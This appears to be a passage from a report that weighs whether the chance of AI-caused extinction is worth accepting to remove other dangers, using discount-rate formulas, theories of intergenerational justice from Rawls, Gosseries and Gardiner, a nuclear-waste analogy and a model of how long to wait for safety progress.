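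### Why later benefits might count for less

One reason for discounting is growing wealth. If people in 2126 are seven times as rich as people today, an extra hundred dollars will matter much less to them. Another is that humanity may have died out by then, leaving nobody to benefit. A third is pure time preference (ρ), the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. A woman with a pure time preference would rather avoid a headache this year than an equally bad one next year, even if she knew she would still be alive and no richer.

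Economists usually combine wealth and time preference in the Ramsey equation, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses in her survey of the debate:

discount rate for money = ρ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as γ does in Jones's models. If ρ is 1%, η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%.

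The wealth part of the discount rate does not belong in a comparison of survival curves. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, but extinction takes whole lives, and a year of life is not worth less because the person living it is rich. If anything, wealth makes later years better, so people have more to lose.

The survival curve already brings the chance of extinction into the comparison, so adding it to the discount rate would count it twice. Without AI, humanity has a 90% chance of existing in year 105, so a year of life then already counts for 90% of a year today. Adding 0.1% to the discount rate for extinction would lower that to 81%. It would also apply that danger to the world with AI, where AI has removed it.

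Bostrom avoids the same mistake with individuals. His models already include each person's yearly chance of death, so his discount rate doesn't also account for people dying before a late benefit arrives. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a constant extinction risk of m a year has the same effect as raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + m. An analyst can therefore include the risk in either the survival curves or the discount rate, but not both. Including it in the discount rate works only if AI leaves the background risk unchanged. The netting argument assumes that AI lowers this risk, so it has to stay in the survival curves.

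### How much transition risk a discount rate allows

Suppose the population and the quality of life never change, so every year in which humanity exists adds the same amount of welfare. Call that amount 1. A year at time t counts for e^(−ρt), multiplied by the chance that humanity survives until then. Adding up all future years gives

value without AI = 1 / (r + ρ)

value with AI = (1 − p) / (r′ + ρ)

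The two values are equal when 1 − p = (r′ + ρ) / (r + ρ). Solving for p gives the tolerable transition risk, the highest p at which this way of valuing outcomes still favours developing AI:

tolerable transition risk = (r − r′) / (r + ρ)

The numerator is how much AI reduces the yearly risk of extinction. The denominator is the combined rate at which extinction risk and time preference discount the future without AI. The table uses the running example (r = 0.1%, r′ = 0, p = 10%) and gives values in present-day years of human existence.

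| Pure time preference (ρ) | Value without AI | Value with AI | Tolerable transition risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | unlimited | anything below 100% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 900 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 167 | 180 | 16.7% |
| 1% | 90.9 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 3% | 32.3 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 5% | 19.6 | 18 | 2.0% |

The 10% transition risk is worth taking if the discount rate is below 0.9%, and too high if the rate is above that. Discounting weakens the netting argument because it shrinks the late benefit while leaving the immediate danger at full weight. Before accounting for extinction, a 3% rate puts 96% of all weight on the first 105 years, compared with only 10% at a 0.1% rate. During those years, humanity is less likely to exist with AI than without it.

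The top row looks absurd because it implies that a 99.9% chance of extinction would be acceptable. This result comes from assuming that a successful transition brings perfect safety forever, which makes success infinitely valuable. With a residual risk of 0.02% a year, the tolerable risk at a zero discount rate falls to the 80% found earlier for the total theory.

At higher discount rates, the residual risk matters much less. With a ρ of 1%, raising r′ from zero to 0.02% lowers the tolerable risk only from 9.1% to 7.3%. But the background risk matters a great deal. If r were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the tolerable risk at the same ρ would be about 1%. If r were 0.003%, McAleese's figure for dangers that accumulate over time, a 10% transition risk would be too high even at a ρ of 0.03%.

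Population growth works in the opposite direction if everyone's welfare counts. Jones and *The Economics of p(doom)* both point out that steady growth at a rate n changes ρ to ρ − n. With a ρ of 1% and growth of 0.5%, the tolerable risk would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%. But that requires the growth to continue indefinitely, and after a thousand years there would be almost 150 times as many people as today.

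### What official discount rates include

Governments designed their discount rates mainly for ordinary public spending and regulation. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to judging projects such as roads and hospitals, used 3.5% a year. Of this, 2 percentage points allowed for growing wealth, 1 point for catastrophes that would wipe out a project's benefits, and half a point for pure time preference. For benefits to health and life, it left out the wealth part and used 1.5%. Both rates fell for benefits more than thirty years away, and the main one reached 1% after three hundred years.

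Applying these starting rates to the running example shows how much depends on what a rate includes.

| Parts of the Treasury's rate used | Rate | Tolerable transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Without growing wealth | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Without growing wealth or catastrophes | 0.5% | 16.7% |

Someone using the headline rate would reject a 10% transition risk that they would accept using only the Treasury's pure time preference. The catastrophe part of the discount rate covers events far less severe than extinction, but including it here would still count some of the background risk twice.

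American agencies have long used rates of 3% and 7% to judge regulations, under guidance that the White House budget office issued in 2003. The Biden administration replaced them with a main rate of 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the older guidance in 2025. The 3% rate reflects what savers earned on government bonds, and the 7% rate reflects what private investments earned before tax. These rates help an official decide whether money would do more good in another project, but they are not estimates of how much a life in 2300 matters. The 2003 guidance suggests trying a lower rate as well when a regulation has important effects on later generations.

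### When the benefit comes early

In Jones's simplest model, the discount rate, ρ, does not affect how much risk to accept. He assumes that society faces all the danger and receives all the extra consumption immediately, and that consumption then stays at its new level forever. Expected welfare is therefore the chance of survival multiplied by a year's welfare and divided by ρ. Halving ρ doubles expected welfare for every choice, so it never changes which choice is best.

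In the running example ρ does not cancel, because the danger is immediate while the protection builds up over centuries. ρ also matters in Jones's second model, where consumption grows with or without AI. The table shows how much risk society should accept in that model if AI brings unlimited wealth at once and γ is 2. Jones subtracts the birth rate from ρ, and lowers the result from 1% to −0.45% to give the future more weight.

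| What AI does for health | Acceptable risk with more discounting | Acceptable risk with less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Halves the yearly death rate | 30.4% | 91.2% |

If AI brings only wealth, patience makes people more cautious. Ordinary growth would make their descendants rich anyway, so AI would just bring that wealth sooner, while the danger threatens everything afterward. But halving the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, is a permanent gain. With less discounting, the future without AI loses weight at 0.55% a year. Dividing 0.5 by 0.55 gives about 91%, the same calculation as for the tolerable transition risk.

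Part of that 91% comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which means that longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. Jones therefore also considers a case where the number of births each year is fixed. In that case, with no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

Bostrom asks a related question about when people now alive should want AI to arrive. Discounting normally makes them want to wait longer, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life that AI might bring more than it shrinks the value of the decades they already expect. But if life after AI is good enough, discounting can make them want AI sooner, because waiting also postpones that better life.

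Suppose the transition risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. With Bostrom's formulas and death rates, if life after AI is as good as life before it, the best delay is about 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years at a rate of 3%. If life after AI is ten times as good, the best delay is about 9.1 years without discounting and 4.1 years at 3%. In this example, discounting begins to shorten the best delay instead of lengthening it when life after AI is about a quarter better than life before it.

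### How a planner would weigh growth against extinction

*The Economics of p(doom)* imagines a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. She wants to make this total as large as possible:

∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) × M(t) dt

C(t) is humanity's consumption at time t, u is the welfare it produces, and M(t) is the survival curve. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without this AI and much faster with it, but with the AI humanity may die out. The main calculations leave out the background risk, so the planner weighs extinction against wealth instead of against protection from other dangers.

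The table shows what she would accept in exchange for growth of 30% a year. It assumes that extra consumption loses value fairly quickly, with a γ of 1.5 (θ in the paper).

| Discount rate | Earliest certain extinction she would accept | Highest immediate extinction risk she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | in 3,567 years | 0.08% |
| 1% | in 613 years | 0.22% |
| 3% | in 196 years | 0.28% |
| 5% | in 118 years | 0.28% |

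An impatient planner would accept certain extinction thousands of years sooner than a patient one. The immediate risk a planner would accept hardly changes with the discount rate, and it stays far below 10% at every rate.

The table shows that patience raises the acceptable risk when γ is 1 but lowers it when γ is 1.5. With a γ of 1, the acceptable risk is 88% at a discount rate of 0.2% and 34% at 5%. The paper explains that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk because it values the later consumption more. That explanation doesn't fit the results for a γ of 1.5. Wellbeing then has a ceiling that ordinary growth would approach anyway, so a patient planner would be risking a long future for little gain from AI.

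The very low figures also depend on how well off people already are. The results imply that the average person in the model today has more than 99% of the highest possible wellbeing, compared with about 86% in Jones's models when γ is 2, so hardly any risk is worth taking to gain the rest. Lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 removes the ceiling on wellbeing and raises the acceptable immediate risk at a 3% discount rate from 0.28% to 45%. With γ kept at 1.5, changing the discount rate from 0.2% to 5% raises the acceptable risk by only about 0.2 percentage points.

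The discount rate matters far more for distant dangers than for immediate ones. With a γ of 1, a planner using a 3% rate would give up 92% of consumption every year to prevent certain extinction in a century, but only 27% at a 5% rate. To prevent an immediate 10% risk, she would give up 87% at the 3% rate and 81% at the 5% rate.

The paper briefly mentions that AI might also reduce the background risk, which would always make developing it more attractive. But it argues that the danger from AI is probably several orders of magnitude larger than the danger AI could remove, and that AI might increase the other dangers too. The earlier formula supports this doubt, since at a discount rate of 3%, removing the whole background risk of 0.1% a year justifies a transition risk of only 3.2%.

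### Whether later lives should count for less

Frank Ramsey, for whom the equation is named, rejected pure time preference in 1928, calling it ethically indefensible and blaming it on a weak imagination. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued similarly in 1992 that distance in time, like distance in space, does not make a death less bad. They also argued that people should account for uncertainty and growing wealth separately instead of hiding them in one discount rate.

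Even a modest rate has extreme effects over centuries. In the example of the buried pathogen, which starts to leak after two hundred years, a ρ of 3% would make four hundred deaths then count about as much as one death today. After five hundred years, it would take more than three million deaths to equal one today.

Discounting also affects people who are already alive. At 3%, a year of a newborn's life at age seventy-five counts for about a tenth as much as a year of her grandfather's life now. *"Future generations" are already here*, a 2012 post on the blog Crooked Timber, claims to have a knockdown argument against any utilitarian theory that discounts future welfare. The overlap between generations is awkward for anyone who wants to discount the future but treat all living people equally. A defender of discounting could reply that the discount applies to the date and not to the person,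 since the grandfather's own later years are discounted at the same rate.

A person might still be entitled to favour her own near future. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations*, a 2019 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, compares this preference to supporting the Knicks. It may be irrational, but a theory that aims to satisfy people's preferences has to count it. This argument does not work between generations, because some people gain and others lose. So Bostrom can reasonably use a 3% rate to study what living people want for themselves, but that does not justify using it to weigh their interests against those of people in 2300.

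The main ethical defence of discounting between generations appeals to partiality. If parents may care more about their children than about strangers, perhaps people may also care more about their grandchildren's generation than about people a thousand years away. *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (Mogensen 2019) calls this "discounting for kinship". Its δ is this report's ρ. Andreas Mogensen attributes the idea to economists, perhaps first Kenneth Arrow. In a talk on the paper, he quotes Stern's judgement that this is the only ethical argument for a positive rate that "has some traction".

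Parfit accepted that partiality might justify giving less weight to later people, but he doubted it could support an ordinary discount rate. People owe something even to strangers, so the weight should level off instead of shrinking towards zero. He also thought that partiality did not excuse inflicting serious harm. Mogensen answers Parfit's objections but finds other limits to the kinship argument. He then argues that most of these limits disappear when a decision concerns the whole global community, as the decision about AI does.

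If the weight levels off, partiality hardly weakens the netting argument. Suppose ρ is 3% and the residual risk is 0.02% a year. The tolerable transition risk is 2.6% with ordinary discounting, but it rises to 49% if the weight of later lives falls towards a floor of 1% of the weight of present lives, and to 76% if the floor is 10%. The floor matters this much because even a small concern for strangers adds up to a great deal over thousands of years. Someone who wants to reject a 10% transition risk because of kinship has to let the weight of distant people fall almost to nothing, which is much harder to defend than favouring her grandchildren.

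Another defence of a positive rate comes from Arrow and the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who worried that a zero rate would demand extreme sacrifices from earlier generations, because each could make a small sacrifice that benefited an endless line of successors. In a simple economy where savings always earn 5% and γ is 1.5, a planner with a ρ of zero would save two-thirds of all income, while one with a ρ of 3% would save about 27%. The AI case is more extreme, since a zero rate could require the living to accept an 80% chance of extinction.

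These are good reasons to doubt that people must do whatever produces the largest total, but weaker reasons to think that a life matters less because it comes later. Cowen and Parfit replied that if the sacrifice is too great, people should say so and limit it directly.

### Whether extinction risk makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner use their model of selfish people and family lines to study discounting that comes only from the risk of death, with no pure time preference. They add a third case, the gene, for which individual death still matters somewhat because a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. Extinction risk counts in full in all three cases because having children does not protect against it.

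They conclude, paradoxically, that when people accept that extinction is more likely than they thought, they have less reason to invest in preventing it, because the future becomes worth less to them. The exception is a measure that people believe will lower the risk, because it also makes the future more valuable to them again.

The formula for the tolerable transition risk shows how large this exception is. Suppose ρ is 1% and a programme would permanently reduce yearly extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the programme justifies a one-off extinction risk of up to about 0.9%. If people come to believe the background risk is 1% a year, the tolerable risk falls to 0.5%, because some other catastrophe will probably end the programme's benefits early.

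The effect is the opposite for a technology that would remove the whole background risk, and the tolerable transition risk rises from 9.1% to 50%. Alarm about pandemics and nuclear war therefore strengthens the case for advanced AI only if people believe that AI would end those dangers without leaving a large residual risk of its own.

The paradox may also have little effect on real decisions. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, although the estimates varied widely. Economic models of whole countries typically use about 5%. Adding 0.1 percentage points, or even a whole point, would hardly change the behaviour of someone who already discounts at 33%. It would matter much more to a patient planner with a ρ close to zero. The paper derives its result from a model and does not test whether people who learn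 about extinction risk become less patient.

### Whether discounting can justify who bears the risk

At a ρ of 0.9%, the running example has the same total value with AI as without it. With AI, a forty-year-old would still face a 10% risk of extinction instead of 3.9%, and humanity would still have a 90% chance of existing in year 500 instead of 61%. A discount rate weights a year of life only by its date, so a year lived in 2070 counts the same whether the person living it went through the transition or was born after it. The equal totals therefore give the forty-year-old no reason to accept her extra risk.

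A high discount rate happens to favour the living when the danger comes early, but harms later people when the danger comes late. At 3%, ignoring other dangers, making everyone's life 1% better for the next fifty years would justify certain extinction in about 162 years. Anyone who chose that rate to spare living people the risk from AI would have to accept this trade. If their real objection is that the living should not have to risk their lives for people who do not yet exist, they can make it even with a discount rate of zero.

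## Applying norms of fairness between generations

Unstaffed mountain huts often have a notice asking hikers to leave the hut as clean as they found it. *Theories of intergenerational justice* (Gosseries, 2008) uses such notices to introduce different theories of what generations owe one another. Developing advanced AI would be like repairing the hut's faulty stove. If the repair works, every later party is safer, but if it goes wrong, the hut burns down with the present party inside and nobody ever stays there again. A discount rate can't settle whether it is permissible for the present party to attempt the repair.

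### Building a house for other people

If the transition to AI succeeds, later people will be safer because of a risk that only earlier people bore. Immanuel Kant noticed a similar imbalance in human progress in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He wrote that earlier generations seem to toil only for later ones, and that only the last will have "the good fortune to inhabit the building". He found this strange but thought it unavoidable if reason was to develop fully in a species whose members die. The Russian writer Alexander Herzen called this imbalance "chronological unfairness", a phrase that McCloughan (2003) quotes in *Kant's Theory of Progress*.

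Kant's former pupil Johann Gottfried Herder objected that this view of history makes earlier people mere means to the happiness of later ones. McCloughan replies on Kant's behalf that people in every generation develop their own abilities too, so they are never only means. He adds that the complaint makes sense only if someone is using the earlier people. Later generations can't do anything to earlier ones, so only Nature or God could be using them.

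These replies don't work as well for AI. The forty-year-old in the running example gets some protection herself, but her risk still rises on balance. The company directors, engineers and ministers who expose her to that risk could decide otherwise.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) considered the feeling of chronological unfairness natural but misplaced. Nobody can repay the dead, so in his view no question of justice arises, though people can still do for their successors what their predecessors did for them. McCloughan answers that this is reassuring only as long as every generation keeps contributing. If the work is one day finished, later generations live off what others did. In the running example, one generation faces the whole transition risk and no danger is left for later generations to face.

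Rawls was also discussing a situation that nobody can change. It is too late to spare medieval peasants their labour, but people can still refuse the transition to AI. Gosseries (2019) argues in *Are inequalities between us and the dead intergenerationally unjust?* that an inequality with the dead can be unjust even if nobody can change it and neither generation treated the other unjustly.

Herder's complaint is weaker when applied to risk than to labour. Kant's builders toil on a house that other people live in. With AI, either the transition succeeds and the people who took the risk survive it, or it fails and nobody is left to benefit. So no later person will owe her safety to people whom the transition killed. If the living have a complaint, it is about being put in danger, and they have it whether or not the danger harms them.

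### Whether a risk of death counts as saving

Rawls called his rule for relations between generations the just savings principle. He imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their social position or talents. *Justice and Future Generations* explains that these people all belong to the same generation but don't know which one. Since they might be early savers or late beneficiaries, they have reason to choose a rate of saving acceptable to both. Rawls at first assumed that they would save because they cared about their children. He later required them instead to choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

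Saving, in this sense, means leaving successors more than one inherited. According to *Environmental Ethics*, an essay on Rawls's theory, the inheritance includes knowledge, culture and skills as well as capital goods. It could presumably also include a world without pandemics. Like other savers, the forty-year-old also gives something up. With AI, her remaining life expectancy falls from 39.2 years to 36, a loss of about 8%, which would be an ordinary savings rate for money.

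But a gamble with extinction differs from saving 8% of one's income, because the loser doesn't keep the other 92%. The gamble also endangers everything that earlier generations saved. A farmer saves by keeping back seed for the spring and eating a little less in winter. Few people would say he was saving if he bet the farm at good odds, even though his grandchildren might end up richer.

Rawls's condition about earlier generations shows the difference. Anyone can wish that all her ancestors had saved 8% of their income. But if each of the last ten generations had taken a 10% risk of extinction to protect its successors, humanity would have had only a 35% chance of surviving until now. A supporter of AI can reply that this gamble happens only once, because a successful transition with no residual risk removes the reason to gamble again. In that case, however, one generation makes the whole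 sacrifice. A chapter on Rawls in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* (2021) describes fair sharing of burdens between generations as one of his conditions for saving.

The purpose of saving is another obstacle. Rawls wanted people to save until they could support just institutions. The Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* explains that they must then maintain those institutions but need not save more. Rich democracies have arguably reached that stage. A supporter of AI could answer that no institution is secure when humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years, so making the world safer is part of maintaining just institutions.

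That is a reasonable extension of the principle, but it doesn't show that people must risk their lives. Gosseries defends compulsory saving by early generations, even though it hurts the poorest of them, because it helps establish institutions that protect basic liberties. Rawls gives these liberties, which include physical integrity, priority over economic gains. The transition to AI would endanger some people's lives to protect other people's, so this ranking doesn't favour either side.

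Suppose someone behind the veil of ignorance has an equal chance of being anyone due to be born over the next thousand years. If she cares only about being born and reaching eighty, she will choose AI, which gives her a 90% chance instead of 58%. If only people alive today are behind the veil, they will refuse AI, because it raises the risk for all of them. Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Contractualism and Future Generations*, emphasize how much theories like Rawls's depend on whom they include. Deciding whom to include is especially hard here because the choice about AI affects whether later people exist.

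Another difficulty is that justice as reciprocity doesn't seem to apply between generations that never overlap, a worry that *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (Brandstedt, 2016) addresses. The people of year 150 can't share today's danger or do anything else in return for their safety.

### When leaving more is unjust

Rawls allowed a generation to leave more than it inherited even after just institutions were secure. Gaspart and Gosseries (2007), in *Are generational savings unjust?*, ask whether Rawls's theory should permit this. Suppose a generation inherits wealth worth 100 and could leave 110. Gosseries argues that the extra 10 should go to the poorest members of that generation instead. If every generation follows this rule, the worst-off people in history will be better off than under any other rule. The rule therefore doesn't favour people merely for being alive now.

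A government can't give today's poor a future without pandemics, as it could give them the extra 10. But the transition to AI imposes a similar burden. A poor farm worker with forty years left would have to accept about six more percentage points of extinction risk so that people born in year 150, who will probably be richer than she is, can live with none. If saving money for them at her expense is unjust, endangering her life for them seems unfair too. The money that companies spend on AI could also pay for clinics that would help her now.

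Gosseries defends a ban on saving even for parents who scrimp for their children, because they may have poorer contemporaries who need the surplus more. He applies the ban only once just institutions are secure and agrees that earlier generations had to save, so it would not have kept everyone as poor as people in the Stone Age.

As an exception, he also says that people who could foresee an earthquake that would strike only the next generation would have to save enough to keep that generation from being worse off than themselves. In the running example, background risk stays at 0.1% a year, so the exception does not apply. Without AI, someone born in year 150 faces a 7.7% risk of extinction over eighty years, the same as a newborn today. If the yearly risk had doubled by then, she would face 14.8%, and the present generation might owe her some protection. The argument therefore counts against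 a risky transition if background risk is steady, but much less if the risk is growing, as Bostrom expects.

### Priority to the worse off

At 2% annual growth, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as people today. If the AI transition succeeds, they will also be safer. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, so they have a reason to object to asking people today to accept more danger for the sake of future generations.

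With AI, the forty-year-old loses 3.2 expected years of life, and a person due to be born in year 150 gains 5.8, including the effect of her better chance of being born. If the forty-year-old's years count double because she is poorer, her loss counts as 6.4 years and outweighs the gain. But if the population stays constant, about twelve people will be due to be born over the next thousand years for each person now alive. When everyone's gains and losses are added up, AI is the worse choice only if a year of life for people now alive counts at least about ninety times as much as a year for people born later.

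Priority to the worse off therefore makes little difference if gains to many people can add up to outweigh a loss to one. Some philosophers reject this kind of addition. The Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022) summarizes a paper in which Marina Moreno concludes that, without such addition, the view that morality should focus on the long-term future has no support. The alternative is to compare people one at a time and ask who has the strongest claim.

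For AI, the answer is close. In the running example, someone with ten years left faces nine more percentage points of extinction risk, while a person born in year 150 faces 7.7 fewer. In expected years, a newborn today loses almost five, and the later person gains about three once she is born. On either measure, the strongest claim belongs to someone alive today, even without extra weight for being poorer. At a transition risk of 5%, it would belong to the later person on both measures. (These comparisons set aside the non-identity problem by treating her as the same person on both paths.)

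Later people also may not be better off. They will be safer only if the transition succeeds, and a war or pandemic that didn't cause extinction could still leave them poorer than people today. Ordinary economic growth makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the objection from priority is only as strong as the forecast that later people will be better off.

### Taking the benefits and leaving the costs

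The philosopher Stephen Gardiner imagines groups of people who live one after another without overlapping. Each group can use goods that benefit it modestly but greatly harm its successors. Later groups can't retaliate or offer anything in return, so every group is tempted to use these goods, and the harms accumulate. Burning fossil fuels is the standard example. Gardiner calls this "intergenerational buck-passing" in the title of his chapter in the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*. He also warns of moral corruption, since people who can easily exploit later generations will be inclined to find excuses for doing so.

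The netting argument seems to reverse this problem, because people alive today would bear the danger while others would receive most of the protection. The table shows that this describes only part of the AI case.

| Choice | Who benefits | Who bears the cost | Gardiner's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a transition risk to end other dangers | Mostly later people | People alive at the transition | Reversed |
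| Accept a transition risk for longer lives soon | People alive at the transition | Later people, who may never exist | Repeated |
| Keep using AI systems that leave a residual risk | Mostly present users | Mostly later people | Repeated |
| Refuse AI and leave the background risk in place | People alive now | Later people | Repeated |

In the running example, the living are safer if they refuse AI, and each later generation will be in the same position. If five generations of twenty-five years each leave the transition to the next, the background risk over those 125 years adds up to 11.8%. That is more than the risk of the transition itself, which humanity will still face. A selfish generation would therefore develop AI too late rather than too early, unless waiting made the transition safer.

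But companies are hurrying to build advanced AI, which would be surprising if they expected only to bear risks for the benefit of people in year 150. They presumably expect profits, and many of their supporters hope for cures, so this case is closer to the second row. If success would give the living twenty more years of life, they could gain from a risk that makes the next several generations less likely to exist. After a failure, no successors would exist to complain, so the temptation to take the risk is even greater than with fossil fuels.

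Real generations overlap, unlike Gardiner's groups. Children can argue with their parents, and grandchildren can vote against policies their grandparents supported. This overlap gives people some reason to consider the next few decades, but it doesn't help someone born in year 150, who will never meet anyone now alive.

### The same limit for every generation

A safety regulator might set one limit on risk for everyone, whenever they live. It could, for example, cap the risk of extinction that any newborn faces before turning eighty. In the running example, without AI, a newborn's risk is 7.7% in every generation. With AI, it is 10% for babies born just before the transition and zero for everyone born afterwards.

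| Limit | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Every generation exceeds it | Only the generation at the transition exceeds it |
| 8% | No generation exceeds it | The generation at the transition exceeds it |
| 12% | No generation exceeds it | No generation exceeds it |

An 8% limit on the risk each generation faces rules out developing AI. Under a stricter limit of 5%, every option leaves at least one generation over the limit, but developing AI leaves only one. Someone who thinks today's level of danger is already unacceptable may therefore favour developing AI, while someone who finds that level tolerable has a reason to oppose it.

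The main objection to an equal limit is that a world can satisfy it and still be terrible. If every generation keeps to the 8% limit by refusing AI, humanity has a 63% chance of dying out within a thousand years. A defender can reply that the limit is only one part of morality, meant to protect people from having to bear too much for others. The limit also gives developers a target of 7.7% for the transition risk. At that level, no newborn would face more danger with AI than without it, though a forty-year-old would still face twice as much.

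### Imposing a danger and failing to remove one

W. D. Ross and Rawls both thought that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Many people likewise think it is worse to fell a tree across a road than to leave a fallen one there. On this view, anyone who builds advanced AI imposes a 10% risk on everybody, while anyone who declines merely fails to remove a danger of 0.1% a year.

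The difference between imposing a risk and failing to remove one need not settle the matter. If imposed risk counts twice as much, the 10% transition risk counts as 20%. The background risk takes about 223 years to reach 20%, compared with 105 years to reach 10%. If imposed risk counts three times as much, the background risk has to reach 30%, which takes about 357 years. To reject the netting argument over every period on this ground alone, someone would have to hold that no benefit, however large, could justify imposing the risk.

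The distinction also becomes less clear when people have caused the background risk themselves. A man who cut down the tree last week can't excuse himself today by saying that he is only leaving it there. In Ord's estimates, which the Intergenerational Justice Review reprints, human-made dangers other than AI carry several hundred times as much existential risk as natural ones. Governments that keep nuclear weapons and let laboratories make dangerous pathogens are also imposing danger.

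That weakens the objection to AI but doesn't remove it. Different people impose the different risks, and an AI company can't justify endangering the public by pointing to the danger from a laboratory that handles pathogens. People who impose a danger can also often just stop. In the same issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review, Johannes Kattan notes that the world's nuclear arsenal has shrunk by 82% since 1986. If a government has a duty to end a danger it created, it should first look for ways to do so that don't create another.

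It is harder to say what people owe their successors for dangers they inherited. Gosseries discusses a rule, derived from John Locke, that each generation must leave the next at least as much as the next would have inherited if the present generation had neither improved nor worsened its situation. Under this rule, people today would not have to deflect asteroids or dismantle bombs built before they were born, but they would have to make up for risks they had added themselves, such as cheaper ways to synthesize viruses. Gosseries defends a more demanding egalitarian view, on which people who have the misfortune to inherit a danger can have a claim to help, regardless of who caused it.

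### Shortening the life of nuclear waste

Nuclear power already involves a choice about whether to accept more danger now in exchange for less danger later. The philosopher Behnam Taebi has examined this choice by comparing ways of handling used reactor fuel.

| Method | What operators do with used fuel | How long the waste stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Open fuel cycle | Dispose of it after one use | About 200,000 years |
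| Closed fuel cycle | Recover uranium and plutonium and use them again | About 10,000 years |
| Partitioning and transmutation | Also separate the remaining long-lived material and destroy it in special reactors | Several hundred years |

Reprocessing, which recovers the uranium and plutonium, creates dangers for people alive today. It involves more handling of radioactive material, and someone could use the separated plutonium to make bombs. Partitioning and transmutation requires reprocessing first, so it carries the same dangers. It has worked in laboratories but would take decades of expensive development before industry could use it.

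Taebi argues that present people have a duty not to harm later ones and a duty to leave them enough energy to live well. These duties can conflict. Breeder reactors, for example, make more fuel than they use but leave very long-lived waste. He gives more weight to avoiding harm, partly because health and safety matter more than energy supplies, and partly because people can influence energy supplies for hardly more than a century, while their waste can hurt people for thousands of years. His view supports transmutation if nuclear power continues.

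He considers the reply that burying the waste deep underground would protect later people without adding to the danger now, but he doubts that anyone can predict what will happen to a burial site, or to the society above it, over such long periods. For example, regulators of the planned American site at Yucca Mountain proposed to give people in the first 10,000 years the same protection as people today, but to allow much higher doses of radiation after that. They argued that nobody could predict conditions so far ahead.

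Taebi justifies the extra danger by arguing that people alive today should deal with the waste from nuclear power because they use most of the electricity. Anyone who wants to pass the risk on, he argues, has to explain why. He recognizes that poor people often live closest to dangerous plants, but says governments should correct that injustice whatever they do with the waste. He also wants engineers to reduce the risk that someone makes bombs from the plutonium, and he leaves open whether the remaining burden is acceptable.

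His argument from responsibility applies only partly to AI. People who use nuclear electricity produce the waste, but nobody produces asteroids, and many human-made dangers began before most people now alive were born. The argument is most convincing for new dangers created by technologies that benefit people now, such as advances in biotechnology. It gives those people a reason to accept some burden to protect their successors, but it doesn't show that a 10% risk of extinction is an acceptable burden.

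The two cases also differ in the consequences of failure. An accident at a reprocessing plant could kill many people and contaminate a region for generations, but later generations would still exist and benefit from any waste that operators had already destroyed. If the transition to AI causes extinction, the people it was meant to protect will never exist. Taebi's duty not to harm later people therefore supports transmutation fairly clearly, but its implications for AI depend on whether preventing someone's birth harms her. If it does not, a failed transition harms only the living, and the duty favours AI as long as the residual risk is lower than the background risk.

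If preventing a birth is a harm, later generations have conflicting interests. Kermisch and Taebi (2017), in *Sustainability, Ethics and Nuclear Energy*, point out that nuclear power creates dilemmas between future generations as well as between them and the present one. In the running example, a government that refuses AI to protect people due to be born in twenty years gives those due to be born in five hundred years a much smaller chance of existing.

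## Asking whether waiting would lower the early risk

So far, the family on the flood plain has had to choose between crossing the river in a small boat and never crossing. If they could spend the summer mending the boat first, they would still reach the hill, with less danger of drowning, but they would stay on the flood plain for one more summer. Similarly, exposing living people to a 10% transition risk is harder to justify if a later transition would give their descendants nearly the same protection at a lower risk.

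### When to stop waiting

Each year of waiting gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk, but it also exposes humanity to another year of background risk. Bostrom mentions a minimalist model of this trade-off that Binder published in 2021. It suits someone who cares only whether humanity gets safely through the transition. If humanity develops AI in year t, the chance of that is

e^(−rt) × (1 − p(t))

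The first part is the chance that humanity lasts until year t, and the second is the chance that the transition then succeeds. Each additional year of waiting reduces the first part by a proportion r, so Binder's rule is to wait as long as the second grows by a proportion greater than r each year.

The rate of safety progress (λ) is the proportional yearly fall in transition risk while development waits. The chance of success then grows by λp / (1 − p) a year. Setting this equal to r and solving for p gives the risk at which waiting should stop:

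p = r / (r + λ)

With a λ of 10% and the running example's background risk of 0.1%, development should begin when p has fallen to about 1%. If p starts at 10%, it takes about 23 years to fall that far.

| Years of waiting | Transition risk by then | Chance that humanity gets safely through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 1.0% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 95.1% |
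| 105 | almost zero | 90.0% |

The last row is the crossing time again. After 105 years the background risk has used up everything that waiting gained.

Ignoring discounting, a one-year delay brings a 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes. If p, the chance that AI kills everyone, is 10%, then a tenth of that added risk makes no difference, because AI would have killed everyone anyway. The delay therefore adds 0.09 percentage points to the total risk of extinction, and it is worthwhile if it cuts the transition risk by more than that.

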